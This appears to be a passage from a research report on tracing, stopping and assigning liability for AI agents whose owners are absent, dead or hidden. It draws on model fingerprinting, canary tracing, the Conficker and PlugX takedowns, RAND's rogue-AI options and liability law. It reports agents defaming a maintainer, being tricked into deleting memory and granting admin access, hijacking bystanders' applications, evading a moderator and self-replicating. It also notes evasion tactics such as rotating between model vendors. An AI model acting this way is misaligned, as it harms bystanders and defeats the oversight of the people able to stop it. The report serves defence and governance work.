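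The records also don't show whether an agent still has an owner. Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether a registered agent is live, which would help separate working agents from placeholders. But the newsletter would pass that test as long as its server kept running, even if its operator had died.

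## Can an action be traced to an agent, a model or a person?

Suppose the newsletter falsely accuses a local builder of fraud, and the builder has only the email as evidence. To find someone who can be held responsible, an investigator has to establish four separate links: from the action to a running agent, from the agent to the model it uses, from the agent to the account that pays for the model, and from the account to a legal person, meaning a human being or organisation that can owe duties and be sued.

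*Attribution* can mean establishing any of these links. An investigator who works out that the newsletter runs on Claude, for example, has identified the model but not which of Anthropic's many customers was using it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* uses only two links, from the action to the agent and from the agent to its principal. It helps an outsider to split the second link, because the model and the account leave different evidence with different companies.

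| Link | Evidence that supports it | Common reasons it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action to running agent | Server logs, account names, network addresses, signatures | A person or another agent was using the account |
| Agent to model | Answers to test questions, patterns of behaviour, vendor records | The model is unfamiliar, or the operator switches between several |
| Agent to paying account | The vendor's logs of model calls | The model is self-hosted, or the vendor has deleted the logs |
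| Account to legal person | Identity checks, payment details, company registers | The name is false, belongs to a front, or belongs to someone who has died |

### The matplotlib agent, February 2026

An incident in early 2026 shows how far an investigation can get without help from the operator. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun was offering code to open-source projects. It ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running agents on one's own machine. According to *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, the agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, on 9 February. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal on 11 February because the project bars contributions from autonomous agents. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name.

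Days later, nobody had claimed the agent. In a series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability" to whoever was behind it.

The evidence for the first link was fairly strong. The code, the attack and a later apology all came through one account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Shambaugh plotted the account's activity and found that it ran for 59 hours without a real break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the attack appearing about eight hours in. One person could hardly have done that by hand, so software was probably running the account. The pattern is weaker evidence about who decided to publish the attack, because an operator could have sent an instruction at any point in those 59 hours.

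Shambaugh also asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if necessary, and to prove they were the operator by sending a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the person controls the account now, but not who wrote a particular post the week before.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* confirms that the operator came forward in mid-February without giving a name. The operator said the agent was a social experiment that ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that they had rotated between models from several vendors so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and did not explain why the agent kept running for six days afterwards.

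Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Some of the evidence consists of small details, such as the spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes in the operator's statement, where the agent's posts have straight apostrophes. But the operator is anonymous, the only activity records come from GitHub, and the configuration file that the operator released could be invented. The percentages are Shambaugh's own judgement and he was the target of the attack, although he sets out the evidence against his view at some length.

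Even after the operator came forward, the public did not know which model had written the attack, which vendor accounts were used to pay for it, or who the operator was. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and chose not to publish them. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive, an outcome that depended on the operator being alive and willing to talk.

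### Which agent was it?

More than one agent may be responsible for the activity recorded under a single account or address. *Auditable Agents* gives an example in which Agent A hands a task to Agent B, which uses an outside tool to fetch sensitive data. The log records B's request but not that A started the task, so an investigator who stops at B will miss A's role. The paper proposes measuring the share of an agent's actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain.

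Asking an agent who owns it is not much use. In one comment, MJ Rathbun referred to guidance from its operator and also claimed to have deployed itself. An agent can also be misled, and may name the last person who made a plausible claim to be its owner. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent checked the permanent user ID and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the same false name, deleted the files that held its memory and handed over administrative access.

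Copying causes a different problem, because it can be unclear which copy is the original agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability, points out that someone can copy an agent's weights alone, the weights and the instructions, or the whole conversation so far as well. If two copies of the newsletter agent exist and one publishes the accusation, both could give the same account of their past. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that only the authorised successor continues the original, because copying an agent's memory doesn't copy its authority. This rule is sensible while someone can authorise a successor, but if the operator has died without naming one, it may pick out neither copy.

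The builder can mostly ignore the puzzle, because a complaint depends on which copy sent the email and who was paying for that copy at the time. Copies that share a vendor account can be traced to the same account, but if each has its own, tracing one reveals nothing about the other.

An agent can also change bit by bit. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical agent that starts on one version of Claude and later gets new weights, new instructions and a new conversation. If the newsletter's model was replaced after it wrote the accusation in March, an investigator who identified the model in June might have found the replacement.

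### From an agent to its model

Researchers can tell models apart by their habits, a technique known as *model fingerprinting*. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) does this with multiple-choice questions that a website shows to a visiting agent as a CAPTCHA, the kind of test websites use to keep out automated visitors. The questions have no right answer, but they work because models have stable preferences among equally reasonable answers.

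Asked 20 times to choose an African animal, Kimi-K2.6 picked the lion every time. Gemini-3.7-Flash picked the zebra 17 times and the lion three times, Claude-Sonnet-5 nearly always picked the elephant, and GPT-5.6-Luna always picked the giraffe. If an unknown agent picks the lion, and these four models are the only candidates and equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent uses Kimi is 1 / (1 + 0.15), or about 87%. The remaining probability is that it uses Gemini. Asking the agent to choose a token for a board game could settle which it is, because Kimi picked the car all 20 times and Gemini never did.

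With ten such questions, Yan and colleagues identified the right model among 25 candidates 99.0% of the time on average. They also tested seven models inside each of four popular agent programs and reached 99.7% accuracy with 30 answers, so the surrounding software does not seem to hide the model's preferences.

Other researchers look at what agents do instead of what they answer. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a classifier identified the model behind a web-browsing agent about ten times as often as chance would, relying heavily on the timing of the agent's actions. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) takes a similar approach to coding agents, using how they check their own work, react to a test that fails temporarily, and handle instructions that conflict with an outdated test.

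All of this works best when the model is already on the investigator's list. For an unfamiliar model, the useful result may be that it matches nothing, which *Known By Their Actions* treats as a reason to collect more data. The agent also has to visit a service that is running the test. Yan and colleagues say a hostile website could also use the technique to choose an attack suited to the visitor's model.

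An investigator can use a fingerprint to find out which vendor to approach or, if the model's weights are public, that there may be no vendor to approach. However accurate fingerprinting becomes, it can't identify an account, because everyone who calls the same model gets the same preferences. The newsletter's answers would match those of a bank's customer-service agent running on the same model. Only the vendor's records connect a particular run to a particular customer.

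### From an agent to a paying account

The vendor has the account and the logs but doesn't know which of its customers' agents emailed the builder, who can't see those logs. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking the email to the account by sending a signal, called a *canary*, through the agent. The agent passes what it reads to its model, so distinctive content placed where the agent will read it should turn up in the vendor's logs.

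An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, runs the procedure on behalf of the victim:

1. *Plant the signal.* The authority works out what the agent reads and prepares content with distinctive features, chosen at random from a longer list. It keeps the selection secret. If the agent answers messages, the authority can simply write to it. If not, the authority has to guess where the agent will go next. For example, a site that the newsletter visits every week could carry a specially written article.
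2. *Ask the vendors.* When the site's records show that the agent has fetched the article, the authority notes the time. It sends each participating vendor the chosen features, a short window around that time, and the minimum number of features that should count as a match.
3. *Search the logs.* Each vendor checks the sessions that were active in the window, a session being one connected run of model calls. It counts how many of the features appear in the text that went into the model.
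4. *Return the result.* The vendor ranks the sessions that reach the minimum. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the candidates to the authority for further investigation. The authority never sees the content of unrelated sessions.

The simplest signal is an exact string, such as an invented reference number that appears nowhere else. The string can be lost if the agent's software summarises a page or transcribes a phone call before passing it on. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use features of meaning and style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. One feature is not distinctive, since many callers are angry, but a particular combination of five within a few minutes might be.

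They tested the method on synthetic twelve-turn conversations, real web pages from a public archive, and an agent attempting fifteen practice hacking challenges. Searching for exact strings recovered every code in the conversations and the challenges. The table gives the results for combinations of features. "Found" is the share of marked sessions or pages that the search identified, and "false" is the share of unmarked ones that it matched by mistake.

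| Setting | Five features, looser minimum | Seven or nine features, stricter minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% found, 1.5% false | 79.0% found, 0.20% false |
| Web pages | 96.9% found, 10.6% false | 76.7% found, 0.23% false |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% found, 3.6% false | 96.9% found, 1.8% false |

The false-match rates for the hacking challenges come from only 150 unmarked sessions, so a single mistake changes them by about 0.7 percentage points. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text and may have made it look more accurate than it is. Chocron and colleagues ran every test on their own data, and a real vendor's logs would be much larger and more varied.

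These figures assume an operator who isn't trying to avoid tracing. Recovery is lower when the operator resists, in some tests much lower, although resisting also tends to make the agent worse at its job. An operator who has died or lost interest isn't resisting, so these figures are probably the relevant ones for an abandoned agent. They may not apply if the operator is hiding.

Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already trace an incident to a person through platform records, payments and court orders, and that this is good enough for individual cases. But they argue that it takes too long when agents cause many incidents at once. For instance, identifying the agents that attacked Hugging Face took separate investigations by two companies, even though both were cooperating.

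The signal may not need to be planted, because Chocron and colleagues' definition covers any passage the agent read that is long enough and unique within the window. In principle, a vendor could have searched its February logs, in the minutes after Shambaugh closed MJ Rathbun's proposal, for the comment he posted when closing it. But the operator rotated between vendors, so someone would have had to ask several of them before they deleted their logs.

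### A hundred wrong accounts

A false-match rate of 0.2% sounds low, but the search is looking for one session among a great many. Suppose 50,000 unrelated sessions are active in the window. (The number is only an illustration, and a large vendor might have far more.) The search will wrongly match about

0.002 × 50,000 = 100

of them. The true session is on the list too, if the search finds it, which in the conversation test happened 79% of the time. Somebody who picked a name from that list at random would be right less than 1% of the time. With the looser setting, which finds 96.4% of marked conversations, there would be about 750 false candidates.

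The method is still useful because it narrows 50,000 sessions to about 100, which staff at the vendor can read to see which one was writing a newsletter. But a match alone is a poor reason to suspend an account and an even worse one to accuse someone. Chocron and colleagues want a review before anyone acts on a result, and stricter thresholds where a mistake would do more damage.

A shorter window contains fewer sessions and so produces proportionally fewer false matches, about ten for 5,000 sessions. Knowing the model helps in the same way. If a fingerprint shows that the agent uses a model responsible for a tenth of the vendor's sessions, the vendor can ignore the rest.

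Repeating the test with new features would help even more. If the same 50,000 customers have one session in each window, and false matches occur independently, only 0.2 customers (0.002 × 0.002 × 50,000) would be expected to match by mistake both times. But the search would be more likely to miss the right account, because it has to succeed twice, and the chance of that is only about 62% (0.79 × 0.79). In practice, false matches may not be independent, since a customer whose agent handles unusual material could match repeatedly.

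### From an account to a person

The protocol of Chocron and colleagues ends once the vendor finds the newsletter's account. Any further tracing depends on what the vendor knows about its customer. The account may belong to someone who died last year or to a company that no longer exists, or it may be under a false name. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* adds the possibility of a "straw principal", a real and identifiable person who has lent their name to somebody else's agent. An investigator who finds a straw principal has identified a legal person, but not the one responsible.

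One person can also run many agents. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. If those people ran all the agents, they ran an average of almost 90 each.

Self-hosted models leave no vendor logs to search, so Chocron and colleagues exclude them from their protocol. The protocol still covers an agent that uses a freely downloadable model through a hosting service, because the service logs the agent's calls.

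Actions would be easier to trace if every agent had an identity that could be checked. Within a company, or among companies that have agreed on common rules, somebody can issue these identities and check them later. Reid and colleagues argue that nobody has the standing to do this on the open internet, where the population of agents has no clear boundary and spans many jurisdictions. A commercial platform can issue identities to the agents it hosts, but it has no reason to do so for agents it doesn't control, and self-hosted agents have no equivalent issuer. Nobody can force agents outside these platforms to register, and an agent with a bad record can return under a new identity.

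The main obstacle to giving agents credentials is more institutional than technical. Reid and colleagues consider the standards for digital credentials mature, and compare agents today to secure websites before Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates browsers use to check a site's identity. No such service exists for agents, and no organisation has both the standing and the money to build one. Credentials are also hard to withdraw, because without a central provider there is no reliable way to warn everyone who might rely on them. Current systems work around this by making credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for years, especially if the person who would have renewed its credential is dead.

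### Where the trail ends for each kind of missing owner

For an agent whose operator has died or abandoned it, the first three links may all hold. If the operator has died, a vendor could still match the newsletter to an account within hours and find a name, an address and a payment card, but the operator could not reply to a letter. The match would still be useful because the builder would know to look for heirs or an estate.

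How far investigators can trace a hidden operator usually depends on who hosts the model. If a vendor hosts it, the weak point is linking the account to a person, because the operator may have used a false name or a front. If the operator hosts it, investigators have only hosting and payment records.

Escape is the one case in which identifying the model could provide most of the evidence needed to trace an agent. An agent that has copied its weights to other machines makes no calls to a vendor, and the machines may belong to bystanders. But if the developer never released those weights, knowing the model would point to the company the agent escaped from. An outsider would struggle to identify the model, because fingerprinting requires testing it beforehand and only the developer could have done that. The developer would have to supply the reference answers or run the comparison itself.

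When someone has deliberately released an agent and given up control, investigators may still be able to find that person through the wallet that first funded the agent or the account that first hosted it. This could matter a great deal to a court, but it would not give the builder anyone who can edit the newsletter. If another agent created this one, the investigator has to trace the chain back through each parent, which requires records from every step.

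## Who can stop the agent after an alarm?

Suppose a mail provider notices that the automated newsletter has emailed ten thousand strangers in one afternoon. It sends a warning to the address on the account, but the operator is dead and nobody reads it. The provider can close the mail account, which solves its own problem, but the agent still has a model, a server and money, and can open another account elsewhere.

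An alarm about an ownerless agent has no obvious recipient, because each company that deals with the agent is responsible only for its own service. Inside one organisation, somebody can reach every agent. Reid and colleagues point out that on the open internet, some risks are not the responsibility of anyone currently able to act on them. Their analysis assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents involved, so it doesn't cover two ownerless agents trading with each other.

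### What each party can cut off

Several parties still have some power over a running agent, whether or not anyone has told them about it.

| Who | What they can cut off | What they leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Every model call from an account | An agent that moves to another vendor or a self-hosted model |
| Hosting provider | The rented machine and everything on it | Copies on other companies' machines |
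| Domain registrar or registry | The agent's web and email addresses | The agent, which can get new addresses |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Money held at the exchange, and the route from there to a bank | Any wallet whose keys the agent holds |
| Token issuer | Balances of its own token, if it built in a way to freeze them | Balances in other currencies |
| Court | Whatever a person or company within its jurisdiction controls | Whatever nobody within its jurisdiction controls |
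| Police | Machines and domains that they can find and may lawfully seize | Machines they can't find or reach |

For most of today's agents, the model vendor can probably act fastest. If it closes the account, the newsletter's software stays on its server with all its passwords, but has no model to choose its next step. The agent may find another model, and it wouldn't need a bank account to do so, because Qu and colleagues name services that sell access to models for cryptocurrency. Nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

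A hosting provider can switch off a machine even when it can't see what the machine is doing, as with the sealed processors that some agents use. But the machine may belong to a bystander, like the Modal customer whose application one of OpenAI's agents took over. Each host also has less power to stop an agent that splits its work among several hosts. Hyperdimensional predicts that groups of agents could spread themselves over dozens of cloud companies and combine models from rival developers.

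Registrars sell domain names, and registries manage all the names with a given ending, such as .com. Either can make the newsletter's website unreachable, which protects readers but doesn't stop the software or its payments.

Money is harder to cut off. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the level of the protocol, the rules that every computer on the network follows. An exchange or a token issuer can still freeze the funds it handles. A freeze stops the agent from paying its next bill, but a server it has already paid for will keep running until the prepaid money runs out.

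A court can order any of these companies to act even when nobody knows who the operator is, but the order works only if its recipient can obey it.

A simple agent needs all of its suppliers, so any one of them can stop it. If the newsletter has one vendor, one server and one wallet, the builder it has libelled needs to persuade only one company to stop serving it. But an agent that can replace its suppliers stops only if it loses them faster than it finds new ones.

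### When copies appear faster than people remove them

Qu and colleagues express this as a race. An agent that copies itself persists when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which working copies appear and λ_takedown is the rate at which people remove them.

The condition also shows how quickly people have to respond to an alarm. Suppose each copy makes r new copies a day and survives for T days on average. Over its lifetime, it makes rT copies. If rT is above 1, each copy more than replaces itself and the numbers grow. They fall only when rT is below 1. (This is the same condition in another form. If copies last T days on average, people remove about 1/T of them each day, and r > 1/T means the same as rT > 1.)

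If each copy of the agent makes a new one every ten days (r = 0.1 per day), the number of copies falls only if the average copy lasts less than ten days. The value of r is invented, because nobody has measured it for a self-sovereign agent.

T runs from the moment a copy starts working until it stops, including the time to detect the copy, attribute it to a machine or an account that somebody can shut down, and act. If most of that time comes after detection, a better alarm helps little. Suppose the three steps take two, nine and four days. (Hugging Face took roughly nine days to learn whose agents had attacked it.) T is then 15 and rT is 1.5, so the agent spreads. Perfect detection would cut T by two days, but rT would be 1.3 and the agent would still spread. Cutting attribution from nine days to three would instead lower rT to 0.9, and the agent would not spread.

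T is also an average over all copies, including those that nobody finds. Suppose people remove 90% of copies within five days, but the other 10% run for a year. T is then

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 365 = 41 days

and rT is 4.1. To bring the average below ten days, the share that escapes notice would have to be under about 1.4%. So a few well-hidden copies can undo a lot of quick work elsewhere.

Acting early also helps because somebody may happen to remove a single copy before it makes another. If copying and removal happen at random and at steady rates, the chance that one copy and all its descendants are eventually removed is 1/(rT) whenever rT is above 1. For rT = 1.5, that is about 67%. For ten copies it is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%.

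People can also try to reduce r. An agent that funds itself can make a copy only when it has saved enough to set one up. If each copy earns $10 a day after expenses and a new one costs $100, r is 0.1. Halving the surplus lowers r to 0.05, which gives people 20 days to remove the average copy instead of ten. Qu and colleagues suggest making fully automated participation in markets more expensive, which would slow copying even if nobody had found any copies.

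The calculation assumes that copies stop independently of one another. Copies that share a vendor account or a wallet may all stop on the same day, which is a good reason to look for something they have in common before trying to stop each one individually.

### Conficker

Nobody has yet had to remove a self-copying agent that had lost its owner, but people have tried to remove malware that had lost its owner. A *worm* is malware that copies itself from one computer to another, and the infected computers form a *botnet*, a network that takes orders from whoever controls it. The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, created one of the largest botnets. It infected as many as 15 million machines, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*.

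Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied the Conficker worm over nearly six years. Each day, infected machines tried to contact 250 new domain names, which the worm calculated from a formula. Its makers had to register only one of these to give orders, so defenders had to block all 250 every day.

In January 2009, Microsoft, anti-virus companies, academics, domain registries and ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, formed the Conficker Working Group. Researchers had worked out the formula that generated each day's domain names, so the group could register or block them in advance. It directed many of the names to *sinkholes*, servers that record which machines connect but send them no commands.

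The group made small mistakes on two days in March, and the attackers used them to update some of the machines. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes the new version, which would generate 50,000 domain names a day under 110 endings from 1 April. Researchers discovered it on 4 March, so ICANN had four weeks to ask all the registries for help. Many were national registries that had no formal relationship with ICANN, and SecurityWeek reports that local laws sometimes hindered efforts to block the names.

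The effort mostly worked. In its own review, the Conficker Working Group (2010) credits the cooperation of ICANN and the national registries, without which it could have done little about the new version of the worm. It says its biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers.

Losing its controllers didn't stop the worm from spreading, because it needed no orders to spread. Asghari and colleagues found that infections kept growing until about the end of 2010, almost two years after the group began its work. In the median country they then fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. CyberScoop reported that Trend Micro, a security company, counted more than 2.5 million infections in 2017, but that total covers the whole year and may include machines that the sinkhole figures don't.

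Asghari and colleagues attribute the peak to the worm running out of vulnerable machines, so r in the calculation above fell by itself. The decline did not come from a successful clean-up campaign. Police arrested several people connected with the botnet in 2011, when the numbers were already falling.

Some countries had set up national centres that sent lists of infected machines to internet providers, which were supposed to warn their customers. Infections fell no faster in these countries than elsewhere. Participants in the German and Dutch schemes told Asghari and colleagues that the providers did receive the Conficker data. The providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer had a controller and seemed harmless. That would have been a mistake, because about 15% of the internet addresses infected with a newer and more dangerous botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in the Conficker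 records. (The overlap was 6% when the comparison was made day by day, which reduces the errors that come from machines changing address.)

The alarms reached providers who could contact the machines' owners, but this apparently made no difference. A provider paid for each call to a customer, while most of the benefit went to other people. A hosting company may make the same calculation when it hears about an odd but paying customer.

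### The PlugX worm

The authorities went further with PlugX, malware for controlling other people's computers remotely, and deleted it from strangers' machines. According to the US Justice Department, China's government paid a group of hackers to develop the version the authorities deleted, which spreads through USB drives.

In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over an internet address that hackers had used to control the PlugX worm and then abandoned. Sekoia's *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses were still contacting it every day. Over six months, Sekoia saw more than 2.5 million different addresses in over 170 countries, though this overstates the number of infected machines because many machines change address frequently.

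Whoever held the address could send commands to the infected machines, and SecurityWeek quotes Sekoia's warning that anyone who took over the server could turn them to malicious use again. An ownerless agent could have a similar weakness. If it takes instructions from an email domain that has expired, whoever buys the domain might be able to shut the agent down or use it for their own purposes.

A single reply from the server could trigger PlugX's command to delete itself. But this left the worm on any infected USB drive, from which it could spread again. Aimé and Meslay also designed a program that would clean any infected drive plugged in when it ran. They considered this program very intrusive because it would delete and rearrange files on a stranger's drive. They called the worm "nearly unstoppable" because of how it spreads.

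Having the technical means to clean the machines did not give Sekoia the legal authority to do so. Aimé and Meslay proposed that each country's police or computer emergency team decide whether to clean that country's networks. Sekoia built a website where officials could choose which networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the records of infected machines, 22 were interested in cleaning the machines, and ten went ahead. The Paris prosecutor and the French Gendarmerie supervised the work, under what The Hacker News (2024) calls a legal framework for those ten countries. The operation sent 59,475 cleaning commands to 5,539 addresses, mostly the simpler deletion command.

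In the United States, the FBI obtained nine court warrants, starting in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. It first tested the command to make sure it didn't affect legitimate functions or collect the contents of people's files. The Justice Department says the operation deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The owners typically didn't know about the infections, and the FBI notified them through their internet providers.

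These figures count cleanups, so they don't show how many infections remained. The 5,539 addresses are about 6% of the number that had been connecting each day, though the two figures may not be comparable because addresses change. Neither figure includes infected drives that weren't plugged in.

The delay is easier to measure. Sekoia controlled the worm's address on 21 September 2023, and the FBI got its first warrant more than ten months later. By then the worm had already been detected, and the command to delete it was simple. For an agent with r = 0.1, a 300-day delay would make rT about 30.

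A court will rightly want to know what an order might break. But the PlugX warrants show that a court can authorise removing software from machines whose owners have done nothing wrong and haven't been asked. The same approach might work for an agent that has moved onto bystanders' machines, provided somebody can find those machines and remove the agent safely.

### How agents differ from worms

The Conficker worm ran on other people's computers at their expense and used so little power that they often didn't notice. A capable AI model needs much more computing, and somebody has to pay for it. Hyperdimensional calls this cost the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI. Companies that rent out computing have staff and billing departments, so they should be easier to reach than millions of households. An agent could steal computing instead, but a large model running on a hijacked machine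 would probably be more conspicuous than a worm.

Vendor-hosted agents are easier still to stop, because thousands of copies may depend on one company. The Conficker worm, by contrast, could keep spreading from an infected machine without any outside service.

Agents may be much harder to stop if they can adapt. After Conficker's makers abandoned it, nobody was left to change the formula that defenders had worked out. A fully self-sovereign agent would make such changes itself. Qu and colleagues suggest that it could watch for bans as well as falling profits, and undo any change that made things worse. The agents on DseWiki adapted on a small scale when they renamed their backups to evade the moderator. If an agent learned what had given earlier copies away, T would get longer.

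Agents' ability to improve themselves is still unreliable. Qu and colleagues note that agents' attempts to do so can make them worse at things they used to do well, so an agent that rewrites its own code may break it with nobody around to repair it. By contrast, the Conficker worm, which did not rewrite its own code, lasted for years.

The comparison probably overstates how hard it is to stop today's agents, which mostly depend on a few vendors, but it may understate how hard it is to stop a self-hosted agent that earns money and adapts. Both worms suggest that taking away a program's controller is much easier than getting rid of the program.

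### Plans for an emergency

Most proposals for dealing with uncontrolled agents try to make their surroundings less hospitable. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how software buys computing, and using CAPTCHAs or human checks in sensitive places. They also want authorities to be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds. They concede that central control of this kind can make such agents less common but can't eliminate them. But a measure that keeps rT below 1 stops agents from multiplying, even if it doesn't prevent every one.

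*Infinite Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise on a more extreme case, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. In the second round, set about a week later, RAND told them that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive. Knowing who or what was behind the attack was one of the main things participants needed to shape an international response. A government that suspects another country is responsible may prepare to retaliate when it should be asking that country to disconnect machines.

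*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, examines three options the United States could use alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the continuity of government. It finds none of them reliable.

The most drastic way to stop an agent is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics below. One explosion produces a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150. The buildings that house data centres might still protect the machines inside, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack. The pulse might also do more harm to the people fighting the AI than to the AI.

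Shutting down the internet would be less violent but may not be possible. Vermeer considers disabling the 13 root servers behind the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. By the paper's count, nine of their 12 operators are American. But many other computers keep copies of the root servers' information, so most lookups would continue for about a day. An AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

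Vermeer's other option is to use software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work, but they don't exist yet. A hunter autonomous enough to beat an uncontrolled AI might itself be hard to control. It would have an advantage in computing power, because a government could give it whole data centres while its target had to find computing power wherever it could.

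The paper excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says that these would probably be better whenever the targets are known. Its findings therefore matter for an agent that has already spread too far for local measures, and have little bearing on a newsletter that is spamming strangers. For an agent that has spread that far, Vermeer mainly recommends preventing the situation and agreeing beforehand on who will do what.

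The Australian government commissioned a report by Reid and colleagues and released it in August 2026. The report identifies who could act on each risk it examines and describes the gap where nobody can. It makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't assign anyone responsibility for acting.

The Conficker group had to arrange cooperation registry by registry during the emergency. According to its review, processes now exist that may make cooperation easier next time. Those processes cover domain names, and a comparable arrangement for agents would also need contacts at model vendors, hosting companies and exchanges, and someone with the authority to ask them all to act on the same day.

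## Who is liable when no owner can be found?

Suppose the newsletter recommends a dangerous dose of a herbal remedy and a reader ends up in hospital. Shutting the agent down won't pay the hospital bill, so the reader needs somebody to sue. Responsibility falls on the people and companies that built, deployed or used the agent, because under current law software isn't a person and a court can't order it to pay damages.

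The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. That was an easy case because the chatbot was on the airline's own website. The sick reader could win the same argument and still be unable to collect damages if no owner can be found.

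### What the reader would have to prove

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, often even if they were careful. Computer-misuse law punishes people who knowingly access computers without permission.

Computer-misuse law is the hardest to apply to agents, because it depends on what a person knew or wanted. Kiran Raj, a former senior US Justice Department official, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act refers several times to acts done "knowingly" or "intentionally". Nothing suggests that OpenAI, or the other companies whose agents broke into outside systems during tests, told the agents to do so. An agent's log may show it planning a break-in step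 by step, but Raj expects prosecutors to have trouble attributing the agent's intention to the company.

They would have the same trouble with an operator who set up an honest newsletter and died before it did anything wrong. Someone who released an agent to commit fraud would be different, because that person chose the crime, even if they left the agent to pick the victims. FBI director Kash Patel has suggested that the bureau will concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes.

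Negligence doesn't require intent. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, gives the example of a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could. The reader might similarly argue that the operator should have had a person check medical advice, or made sure the agent would stop if nobody was supervising it.

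Product liability raises a different difficulty because the harm came from words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A US appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because it didn't consider the ideas in a book to be a product. It remains unsettled whether an agent's advice is more like a book or a faulty appliance.

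### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

The change is smaller than it may sound. According to the Senate Rules Committee's analysis, there was no known case of a defendant winning with that argument, and the law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The reader still has to prove that a particular defendant was careless, or sold a defective product, and that this caused the illness. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's fault. Business groups had worried that courts might read the bill as excluding such evidence,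 and the legislature amended it in September 2025 to make clear that it doesn't.

A model vendor can't defend itself in a California court by blaming the agent, but it can still blame the operator. This matters a great deal when the operator has died without any money. Suppose a court finds the operator 80% at fault and the vendor 20%, and sets the reader's losses at $50,000 in hospital bills and $50,000 for pain. Under California's ordinary rules on shared fault in negligence cases, each defendant can owe all of the financial loss but only its own share of losses such as pain. The vendor would owe $50,000 plus 20% of the other $50,000, or $60,000. Only the operator would owe the remaining $40,000, so the reader would not recover it.

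That example assumes the vendor is liable at all. A vendor that supplied a general-purpose model and knew nothing about the newsletter might persuade the court that it bore none of the fault.

### The European Union's providers and deployers

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on two parties. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer has to assign competent people to do so.

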